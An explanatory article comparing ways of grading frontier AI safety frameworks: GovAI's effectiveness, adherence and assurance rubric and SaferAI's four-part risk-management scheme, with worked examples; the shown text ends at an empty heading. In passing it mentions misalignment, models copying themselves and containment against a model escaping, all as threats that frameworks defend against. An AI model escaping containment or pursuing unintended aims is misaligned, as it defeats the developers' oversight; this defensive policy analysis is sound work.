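# How to Break Down the Quality of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: The Main Schemes Compared

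## What is a frontier safety framework, and what could it mean for one to be good?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The catastrophes are usually attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over an AI system. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, though the paper calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

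Companies began writing frontier safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since then, the European Union and California have attached legal duties to them, and several outside groups have started to grade them. These groups rank some companies differently, partly because they assess different things. The question of whether a framework is good combines at least four separate questions.

### What a framework contains

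Most frameworks share a basic logic. The company names the threats it is worried about and sets a capability threshold for each, meaning a level of model ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. It then tests its models to see how close they are to these thresholds, and it states who decides what happens next.

Here is an invented example of such an if-then commitment: "If our tests show that a model can guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen, we will not release it until the attackers we hire fail to extract that guidance in at least 99 of 100 attempts."

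The threat is a biological attack by an amateur, and the capability threshold is the ability to guide that amateur from start to finish. The safeguards are measures that stop the attackers, such as filters on what users can ask and what the model can answer, and the standard for judging whether they are strong enough is the figure of 99 in 100. The decision rule is that the company won't release the model until the safeguards meet that standard.

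Real commitments tend to be looser than this. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The wording alone does not establish how much help is significant. OpenAI uses two levels, requiring safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" and during development for one that reaches "Critical". The "Critical" requirement applies whatever the release plans, since a model can do harm before its release if, for example, someone steals it.

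METR, a research organisation that helped to popularise these policies, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and found nine recurring elements, though only half of the frameworks had all nine. All twelve described measures against misuse of a released model, and eleven described security against theft of the model. Nine set capability thresholds. Only eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. Only seven committed to testing models in a way that draws out their full ability, and without such testing a model can look safer than it is.

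Frameworks also cover different threats, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation of people, as well as misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs. It leaves out the danger of models acting and copying themselves on their own because it considers research into that danger still immature.

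### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November. OpenAI published its policy in December 2023, followed by Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, a small developer of coding models, in July 2024.

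What turned a habit of a few companies into an industry norm was a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more joined later. The commitments have three outcomes:

1. Companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. They set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, say how they will stay below them, and in the extreme do not develop or deploy a model at all.
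2. Companies are accountable. They adhere to their own commitments and assign the roles and resources to do so.
3. Companies are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

Under the text agreed in Seoul, companies rather than governments set the thresholds. Each company was to set its own with "input from trusted actors" and explain how it had chosen.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six that had published nothing comparable, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

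Companies keep revising their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions from the twelve companies, nine of them from Anthropic, including some that replaced an earlier version under the same label. Any grade therefore applies to a single dated version and can become obsolete within months.

Two legal regimes now rely on these frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice offers them a way to comply. Zhu writes that companies that sign the code must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the AI Office, which supervises them. Signing is optional, but a company that declines must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's duties for these providers began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power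 to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The EU postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also deal with safety frameworks (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead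 writer, describes California's law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and disclose their evidence for public bodies to check.

California therefore largely holds a company to promises that the company wrote itself. The EU Code is more prescriptive. For example, it requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California may move the same way. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on 18 November 2026 that the state, rather than companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent testing should be mandatory. As of early December, these are still proposals and the existing law stands.

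Legal requirements have led companies to write longer frameworks, though perhaps not much firmer ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with new or fuller frameworks as the compliance deadlines approached. It also criticizes these frameworks for having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

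### Four things "good" can mean

Alaga and colleagues argue for grading frameworks because it can expose weaknesses, push companies to outdo one another, prepare regulators for judgments they may have to make, and help the public recognize when a company overstates its caution. Grading frameworks requires some idea of what makes one good.

Calling a framework good could mean four things. The first is that its text is complete and clear, so that it covers what it should and two careful readers would agree on what the company has promised. The second is effectiveness, which means the framework would keep risks at an acceptable level if the company followed it. The third is adherence, which means the company will follow it. The fourth is assurance, which means third parties can establish that the framework is effective and that the company follows it. The last three match the Seoul outcomes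 fairly closely. None of those outcomes is specifically about clarity of text, although little else can work without it.

The invented commitment about pathogens is good as a text because it names a capability, a number and a consequence. But suppose the company gives its hired attackers two hours each, while a determined outside group would have months. The safeguards pass the test, the company releases the model, and the group gets its guidance anyway. The plan has then failed even though the company kept its commitment in full.

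Graders who read only the text cannot easily catch this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of all twelve frameworks by the research organisation SaferAI, acknowledges the problem. A company could score well in this assessment for defining capability thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

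A company can also fail to follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Better wording would not have prevented this. The lapse does not lower xAI's score in their assessment, because they take each framework at face value. For the same reason, a company with careful internal practice but a thin framework will look worse than it is.

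A framework can lack assurance even when everything else about it is in order. The figure of 99 in 100 comes from the company's own tests. If the company publishes no results and lets in no auditor, outsiders have little reason to believe that the framework is sound or that staff follow it, even if both are true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Openness does not make safeguards effective, however. A company could disclose everything and thereby let outsiders establish that its safeguards are poor.

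The four also interact, so a high mark on one is hard to interpret without the others. A company that promises little can easily achieve perfect adherence. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. A promise to consider something is hard to break, and it is also hard for an outsider to show that the company has kept it.

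### How a grader turns quality into a score

A grader has to break "quality" down before marking anything, usually into criteria, which are properties that each receive a grade. Since most criteria are too abstract to mark directly, graders often add indicators, which are more concrete questions that help to settle the grade. For instance, Alaga and colleagues have a criterion called robustness, which is whether the framework accounts for uncertainty. They suggest grading it by asking whether the company leaves safety margins, uses more than one method to find and reduce risks, stress-tests the framework and keeps it under review. Usage varies, and the Future of Life Institute calls the lowest-level items in its index "indicators".

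Some graders stop at a list of grades. Others want one number for each company, and for that they need weights, which state how much each criterion counts. If the weights w add up to 1 and the scores are s, then

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Changing the weights given to different criteria can change which framework ranks higher, even when the frameworks themselves stay the same. In an invented example, framework A scores 80 for its thresholds and 30 for its governance, while framework B scores 40 and 60. With equal weights, A wins by 55 to 50. If governance counts for three quarters of the total, B wins by 55 to 42.5.

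No way of weighting the criteria is neutral. Alaga and colleagues assign no weights to their seven criteria, though they say the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. They advise against a single overall score because it would lose too much detail. A reader who averages their grades anyway is weighting the criteria equally, perhaps without realizing it.

The choice of criteria matters more than their weights. A reader who dislikes the published weights can change them and recalculate, but a property with no criterion always has a weight of zero. A grader may still let it influence the score for another criterion, but doesn't have to, and readers can't tell from the scores whether this happened. For example, SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, drew on everything the companies had made public, including research papers. Its later assessment covers only frameworks, partly so that companies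 that publish a lot gain no advantage. That decision is defensible, but it means that a safety practice described only in a research paper now gets no credit.

The level of risk a company accepts could be neglected in this way. A framework is effective if it keeps risk at an acceptable level, but Alaga and colleagues observe that there is no universal standard for what is acceptable and that each developer sets the level itself. Suppose one company tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and another tolerates 1 in 100, and both have plans that hold the risk exactly there. A grader who takes each company's own level as given would pass them both. To tell them apart, a scheme must also assess how much risk each company accepts. It could do this without assessing whether the company was entitled to choose that level for everyone else, which is a separate question.

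## How does the split into effectiveness, adherence and assurance work?

Alaga and colleagues published their rubric in September 2024 through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Only a few companies had a framework at the time, which may be why the rubric describes the qualities of a good framework and includes little about particular practices. Its three categories contain seven criteria, and 21 indicators make the criteria more concrete.

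| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Is there a good case that following the framework would keep risks acceptable? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would the framework still work if some of its assumptions were wrong? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
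| Adherence | Feasibility | Is the company able to do what it has promised? | Difficulty of the commitments, competence of the developer, resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Are its staff likely to do it? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the means and the authority? | Access to resources, autonomy |
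| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders tell what the company has promised, and why? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationale |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework and the company's conduct under it? | Expert review, audits |

### What counts as evidence

A grader judging credibility needs an argument that connects the company's measures to lower risk, since a bare statement that its filters are excellent would be weak evidence. A strong argument traces the steps from a model's ability to a catastrophe, shows which step each safeguard interrupts, and supports this with tests and the views of outside experts. The Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed makes a start on this by setting out threat scenarios for each catastrophe and the abilities a model would need to enable them.

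Evidence can also stay weak after a company has tried hard to improve it. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it could run. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, especially since more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

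Robustness concerns what happens when the company is wrong. When it was unclear whether models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to them, which is fairly strong evidence of robustness because it left a safety margin in practice. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that were not already on its list. Without such a process, a framework can fail because of a threat its writers never thought of, even if it handles the others well.

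Feasibility is whether a company is able to do what its framework promises. Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, combines tighter security with filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company has run it since May 2025, which is about the best evidence of feasibility there can be. By contrast, Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that SL5, RAND's standard for security meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". A company that promised to reach SL5 soon would therefore score poorly on feasibility, even though its plan would be strong on paper.

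Compliance is a separate criterion because staff may neglect a promise that the company is able to keep. A grader looks for someone responsible for each commitment, incentives that don't conflict with it, and people who check that it is kept. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with Anthropic's policy and that staff can report possible violations anonymously. But Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors, although a company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

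Empowerment is close to compliance, but an invented case shows the difference. Suppose a safety officer owns the framework, has every incentive to carry it out and reports to an attentive board. To run the required tests, though, she has to ask the head of product for staff and computing time, and he has a launch in two weeks. Her own budget and the authority to delay the launch would be strong evidence of empowerment. Frameworks often don't specify such things. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, which would help on this criterion.

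For transparency, the grader checks whether the text is clear and complete and gives reasons. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a weak example from OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, where the company called its own risk thresholds "speculative". An outsider can hardly tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that the company may still change. Anthropic's Risk Reports are stronger evidence of transparency. The company has committed to publishing them every three to six months, with an assessment of overall risk and its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way.

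External scrutiny is strong when reviewers are independent, have the information they need and can publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic has a third party check each year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from management, has also been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Before that change, Williams and Freund complained that the company set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact, while independent review of the reports applied only under narrow conditions. A grader would have to decide how far the change answers this complaint, since the Trust may not request any reviews.

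Anthropic appears so often in these examples partly because it discloses a lot. The Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic's transparency "industry-leading". A grader would have much less evidence on all seven criteria for a company that behaved equally well but published less.

### From evidence to a grade

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The grade depends on how well the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

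The tests can give different results. Suppose that two companies each ask one outside expert to read their framework before publication. One makes models well behind the frontier, and the other has a model that may be able to help build a biological weapon. Both satisfy the criterion of external scrutiny to the same extent, but the effort is far less adequate for the second company. If the second company could also easily afford a full audit, it has more room for improvement too. Identical measures can therefore earn different grades, because the grader judges how good a measure is for the company that adopts it.

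Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. The simplest is a survey, in which experts read the framework and grade it on each criterion. Surveys are cheap and can include many people, but respondents who have only the public text must guess at much of what happens inside the company.

In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see an anonymous summary of the others' views and reasons, and then revise their own grades over one or more rounds. This gives someone who has noticed a flaw a chance to persuade the rest, with less pressure to agree with the most senior person. The method also works at a large scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a Delphi study of 272 experts, though they prioritized risks rather than grading frameworks. Agreement among experts is still limited evidence, because people who lack the same internal information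 may make the same mistake.

An audit gets around this by letting the grader inspect the company. Homewood and colleagues have worked out how that could go for adherence. The auditor can use the framework as it stands, or translate it into a list of controls and check each one, or treat it as a set of processes and judge how mature each process is. Take the invented commitment about pathogens, under which hired attackers had to fail in 99 of 100 attempts. As a list of controls, it might become:

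1. The attackers tested the same version of the model that the company released.
2. They made at least 100 attempts, and someone other than the product team recorded the results.
3. The person who approved the release had seen those results beforehand.

An auditor can check all three from logs, contracts and interviews, but the list leaves out whether 99 in 100 was a sensible standard. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews, which establish whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which establish whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. In the rubric's terms, compliance reviews assess adherence and adequacy reviews mostly assess effectiveness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish how much confidence different third-party audits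 can support.

Nobody appears to have published grades under the rubric. In a March 2026 revision of their assessment, Stelling and colleagues list it as a proposal that its authors did not apply. Even Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, discussed the strengths and weaknesses of Anthropic's new policy at length without using the rubric's grades. So there is no data on how often two experts would agree on a framework's grade, or on whether high grades are associated with safer conduct.

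### How the three categories fit together

Effectiveness is conditional. The grader imagines that the company follows its framework to the letter and asks what would happen to the risk. Adherence supplies the probability that this condition holds. A rough way to combine the two is

expected share of risk removed = p × r + (1 − p) × u

where p is the chance that the company follows the plan, r is the share of the risk that the plan removes if the company does, and u is the share it removes if the company does not.

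Suppose an ambitious plan would remove 90% of a risk but has a 30% chance of being followed, while a modest plan would remove 50% and has an 80% chance. If an unfollowed plan removes nothing (u = 0), the ambitious plan removes 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the risk on average, and the modest plan removes 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A grader who looked only at effectiveness would pick the ambitious plan, even though it removes less risk.

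Assuming that an unfollowed plan removes no risk is a fairly harsh simplification, because companies seldom abandon a plan completely. They might install the filters but skip the security upgrade. If unfollowed plans still removed some of the risk, the ambitious plan would gain more because it is less likely to be followed. The two plans remove the same amount of risk when u is 26%, and the ambitious plan removes more above that. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether companies that break some of their commitments break all of them.

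Alaga and colleagues ask for letter grades and supply no such probabilities, so the arithmetic only illustrates their logic, but it does fit a real disagreement. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, kept its existing safeguards and recast some harder measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

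Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry about this less than other critics do, in part because they had already thought it unlikely (a low p) that the company would pause. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Someone who believed that Anthropic would have paused could read the same two documents and reasonably conclude that the company had given up a great deal. The disagreement depends on how each reader expects the company to behave, which the policy's wording cannot settle.

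There is some reason to be cautious about such predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarks that show where content came from, and worst on securing their models against theft. A single figure for a company's adherence would hide these differences, and the poorly kept commitments may matter more.

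Assurance concerns what outsiders can know about effectiveness and adherence, and is not a separate term in the formula. Two companies could each remove 40% of a risk, the first with published test results and an annual audit and the second with neither. The danger is the same, but a regulator has good grounds for trusting only the first, because the regulator can't tell the second from a company that removes 5%.

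Yet assurance can change the outcome by changing p. Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to make companies more compliant, citing research in which employees performed better when they anticipated an audit. Reviewers may also find lapses the company has overlooked. If a yearly review raised the chance that a company follows the ambitious plan from 30% to 50%, that plan would remove 45% of the risk, more than the modest one. However, the evidence comes from other settings, so the size of the effect in AI companies is unknown. A review can also do harm if it wrongly clears a company and creates a false sense of security.

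Separating the categories makes it easier to see two kinds of failure. A company may have a sound plan that nobody carries out, or it may follow its plan faithfully when no outsider can check that it does. In the second case, the company may be keeping everyone safe, but it is asking outsiders to trust it, and a less careful competitor can ask for the same trust.

### Whose acceptable level?

Averages like 27% and 40% don't show how likely each plan is to reduce the risk enough. Suppose the risk is acceptable only if the company removes at least 80% of it. The ambitious plan then has a 30% chance of success and the modest plan has none, so the ambitious plan now ranks higher. A grader can't say which plan is better without knowing what level of risk is acceptable and whether falling just short of it has any value.

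The rubric does not settle this, since it leaves each developer to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Under the credibility criterion, the grader assesses the case that risks will stay acceptable, so a company can strengthen its case by accepting more risk. If it lowers the bar from 80% to 40%, the modest plan passes with no change to its safeguards. An expert might well mark the company down for this, since effort has to match the stakes. But no indicator requires this, and another expert could accept the company's bar without misapplying the rubric.

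### Six limitations

One of the six limitations that Alaga and colleagues acknowledge is that their criteria may not be exhaustive. A critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggests what might be missing. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews five frameworks and argues that companies should estimate the chance that they fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect it or cannot provide adequate safeguards. It also argues that they should estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards, and halt any approach whose risk to society exceeds its expected benefits. A grader could consider most of this under credibility and robustness. The comparison with benefits is harder to place, since a plan could keep a risk at the level the company has chosen and still not be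 worth it for everyone else.

Several of the criteria are also hard to measure, especially when frameworks are vague. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing sufficiently loose commitments becomes a box-ticking exercise. They mainly suggest that companies replace optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, but it could have named the conditions for doing so. Reviewers could help by listing every commitment that was too vague to check. Even then, measuring compliance depends on what employees disclose, and they may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a launch.

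The third difficulty is that good grading takes expertise in AI safety, which is scarce. For audits, Homewood and colleagues propose that two kinds of firm work together. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and protect secrets but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the models but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. Together they could supply the skills each lacks, though the audit would cost more and it might be unclear who was responsible for the result. This arrangement helps less with grading effectiveness, because even the best-informed people disagree about how dangerous the models are.

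Graders may also struggle to tell neighbouring tiers apart. An A should be easy to distinguish from an F, but the choice between a B and a C could depend on the grader's temperament. Stelling and colleagues have the same problem with their percentage scale and admit that reasonable evaluators might disagree. They had several researchers compare the scores across companies, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Graders using the rubric could do the same. Their judgments still wouldn't be objective, but readers could see where the graders disagreed.

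The lack of weights is another limitation, although Alaga and colleagues offer a formula for anyone who still wants an overall grade. Stelling and colleagues chose weights based on their own view of what matters for managing risk. The conditional logic is also a problem for any weighted average, because an average lets a high grade in one category make up for a low one in another. But in the formula above, a plan with no chance of being followed removes nothing beyond u, no matter how good the plan is.

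The remaining limitation is that the rubric gives companies little practical advice. A company with a D for robustness learns that it should account better for uncertainty, but it may not know what to change. Stelling and colleagues similarly object that a criterion such as robustness leaves open which practices would satisfy it. They instead use 65 narrower criteria and suggest specific improvements for every company on each one. They expect that a framework that scores well on these would also do well on broader rubrics. That is plausible for transparency and parts of robustness but doubtful for adherence, since a company can write down excellent practices that it has no intention of following.

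## How does the breakdown into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance work?

SaferAI's scheme lists the tasks a company has to do to manage a risk, whereas GovAI's rubric lists qualities. The tasks are to find the risk, work out how large it is, reduce it, and give people the responsibility and authority to do all this. A company with a low mark can therefore see which task it has neglected. The tasks come from industries that were managing dangerous technology long before language models existed.

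### The cycle behind the four parts

ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. The organisation first decides what to assess and sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats those that are unacceptable. Throughout, it monitors the risks, consults the people they concern and keeps records. It repeats the process when circumstances change.

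*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapted this kind of cycle to frontier AI, and SaferAI's grades follow that version. It drew on two models rather than directly on ISO 31000. The first was a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, which found five steps common to risk management in most industries. The second was the four-function AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

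| Component | What the company does | Raz and Hillson's step | NIST's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Lists known risks, searches for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm | Identification | Map |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Sets a risk tolerance and turns it into things it can measure | Analysis, and part of planning | Measure |
| Risk treatment | Puts safeguards in place and monitors them | Treatment, and control and monitoring | Manage |
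| Risk governance | Settles who decides, who advises and who checks | Part of planning | Govern |

In ISO 31000, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the start. Campos and colleagues move this step into risk analysis because the unit for measuring acceptable risk may depend on the type of risk, such as money for cyberattacks and deaths for biological risks. They make governance a separate component because AI has little regulation and its risk management is new.

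They also use "treatment" more narrowly. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can treat a risk by passing it to someone else or by accepting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "mitigation" instead, to exclude options that do not themselves reduce harm, and Campos and colleagues likewise count only measures that reduce the risk. The narrower meaning makes sense for risks to the public, because a company's insurance against lawsuits after a cyberattack does not protect a hospital from losing its patient records.

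### One risk, from scenario to decision

One example is the risk that criminals use a model to break into the networks of large companies. All the numbers below are fictional, and only some come from Campos and colleagues.

The company should find this risk easily, because the literature on AI risks discusses it often. Campos and colleagues would let a company leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The company should also run open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that are not on any list. Testers might discover, for example, that the model can now read very long documents. Even if it learned nothing dangerous in training, it could then become dangerous when a user pastes in papers containing the missing knowledge, and the company would have to revise its assessment.

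Risk modelling comes next and breaks the path to harm into steps. In this example, a criminal group gets the model to help despite the safeguards, the group uses that help to break into a network, and the intrusion causes at least $500 million of damage.

The company then sets its risk tolerance, say a chance of less than 1% a year that the model enables such an attack. If damage is hard to express in money or deaths, Campos and colleagues accept a described scenario paired with a probability, such as a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They compare the tolerance to a budget. A company that values coding ability might use much of its tolerance on the cyber risk that comes with it, leaving less for other risks.

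Engineers testing a model can't directly measure whether it meets a tolerance such as a maximum yearly chance of a $500 million attack. The company therefore needs two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high the risk is, such as the model's score on a test of hacking. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks it stops. The company sets thresholds for them in pairs, so that if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach the matching one.

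The risk model connects them. For small risks, a simple version is

yearly risk ≈ n × s × c × d

where n is the number of serious attempts a year, s is the share that get past the safeguards, c is the chance that the model's help then gets the group into the network, and d is the chance that an intrusion causes at least $500 million of damage.

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, d is 5%, and experts think c is 10% for a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. With no safeguards, the risk is 20 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 10% a year, ten times the 1% tolerance. To bring the risk down to 1%, the company has to reduce s to 10%. So if the model reaches 60% on Cybench (the KRI threshold), the safeguards must stop at least 90% of attempts (the KCI threshold). Campos and colleagues pair the same Cybench score with a level of security against theft. A company would need both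 the safeguards and the security, because a group that steals the model doesn't have to get past the company's filters.

Once the company has fixed any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the third follows. If a better model raises c to 40%, the safeguards must stop 97.5% of attempts. If the company can't get above 90%, it must pause development until it reaches 97.5%. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, since few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and a company can mostly vary only how capable its models are. The company could instead raise its tolerance to 4%, which would let the better model pass with the old safeguards.

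The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs, and c is particularly hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi study in which experts would work out which tasks a model must be able to do to raise a crime group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test, so its scores would have a real-world meaning that ordinary benchmark scores lack. But errors in the estimates multiply, so if the experts put both c and d at half their true values, the real risk is four times what the company thinks. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a pair of thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance.

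The company then chooses its safeguards. Because it knows it must stop 90% of attempts, it can compare combinations of deployment measures, such as filters, refusal training and customer identity checks. Containment measures protect the model from theft or keep a model that acts on its own from escaping.

SaferAI's "assurance processes" are ways of showing that a model with dangerous abilities won't use them to cause harm on its own, with no attacker involved. They have little to do with assurance in GovAI's sense. One possible KCI is the share of the model's internal components that researchers can explain. Nobody had demonstrated a process with strong guarantees by early 2025, so Campos and colleagues ask companies for a credible plan to develop one and a statement of the assumptions behind it.

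The company keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release. It should repeat its tests whenever the computing power used in training grows by a set amount. It should also repeat them at fixed intervals, because people keep finding better tools and prompts for a finished model. The testers should try at least as hard as real attackers would. The company also has to watch for changes in the outside world. If criminals start using language models more and the number of attempts doubles to 40, the safeguards have to stop 95% of them, even though the model hasn't changed.

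Finally, the risk owner, a senior manager responsible for this particular risk, has to decide whether to release the model. Suppose the model scores 60% shortly before launch, and hired attackers get past the safeguards in 14 of 100 attempts. The risk is then about 1.4% a year, which is too high for her to approve the release. She can improve the filters, restrict access so that fewer groups try, or wait.

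A chief risk officer advises the person making the decision and challenges her reasoning, but doesn't decide himself, so he has no launch of his own to defend. The board oversees both of them, and internal auditors report to a board committee rather than to the managers whose work they check. A risk register records who is responsible for each risk, how large it is before and after safeguards, which thresholds apply and the company's next steps.

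Campos and colleagues want companies to set tolerances and thresholds before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure than just before a launch. Companies can also use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the computing power and data that go into it, to estimate early which safeguards they will need. Some safeguards, such as strong security against theft, can take a long time to build.

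### Turning the cycle into 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues used this model to assess twelve published frameworks. They divided its four components, which they call dimensions, into 65 criteria, and for each criterion they wrote a checklist of what a framework should contain. They scored every framework on every criterion, which gave 780 scores.

Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it covers it fairly well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think the difference between nothing and almost nothing should be measured more precisely than differences in the middle.

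For instance, one criterion is whether the company says how often it will test its models, in terms of both time and computing power. Anthropic's framework specified both and scored 100%. Naver promised tests every three months or whenever performance had grown sixfold, and scored 90%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

Another criterion is whether the company sets a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1% on successful attempts to get around them. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on this criterion. The invented commitment about pathogens would probably have scored higher, because it sets a target of 99 failures in 100 attempts.

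The four dimensions count equally, but the criteria within each have different weights. For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues take the better of two scores, because a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For example, a company that doesn't commit to rigorous tests of its own can still get full marks if it has outsiders run them.

One researcher gave the initial scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and another did so for governance. Two others then reviewed everything, checking that the reasons for the scores were sound and that the team had treated the companies alike. The team repeated this process until few disagreements remained, and rescored the affected criteria when a company changed its framework. The frameworks total just over 100 pages, and the published reasons and suggestions total more than 100,000 words.

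This procedure is good at catching slips and inconsistencies. It can't show how often two people scoring independently would agree, because the reviewers started from someone else's scores. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, one of the twelve.

### What the twelve frameworks scored

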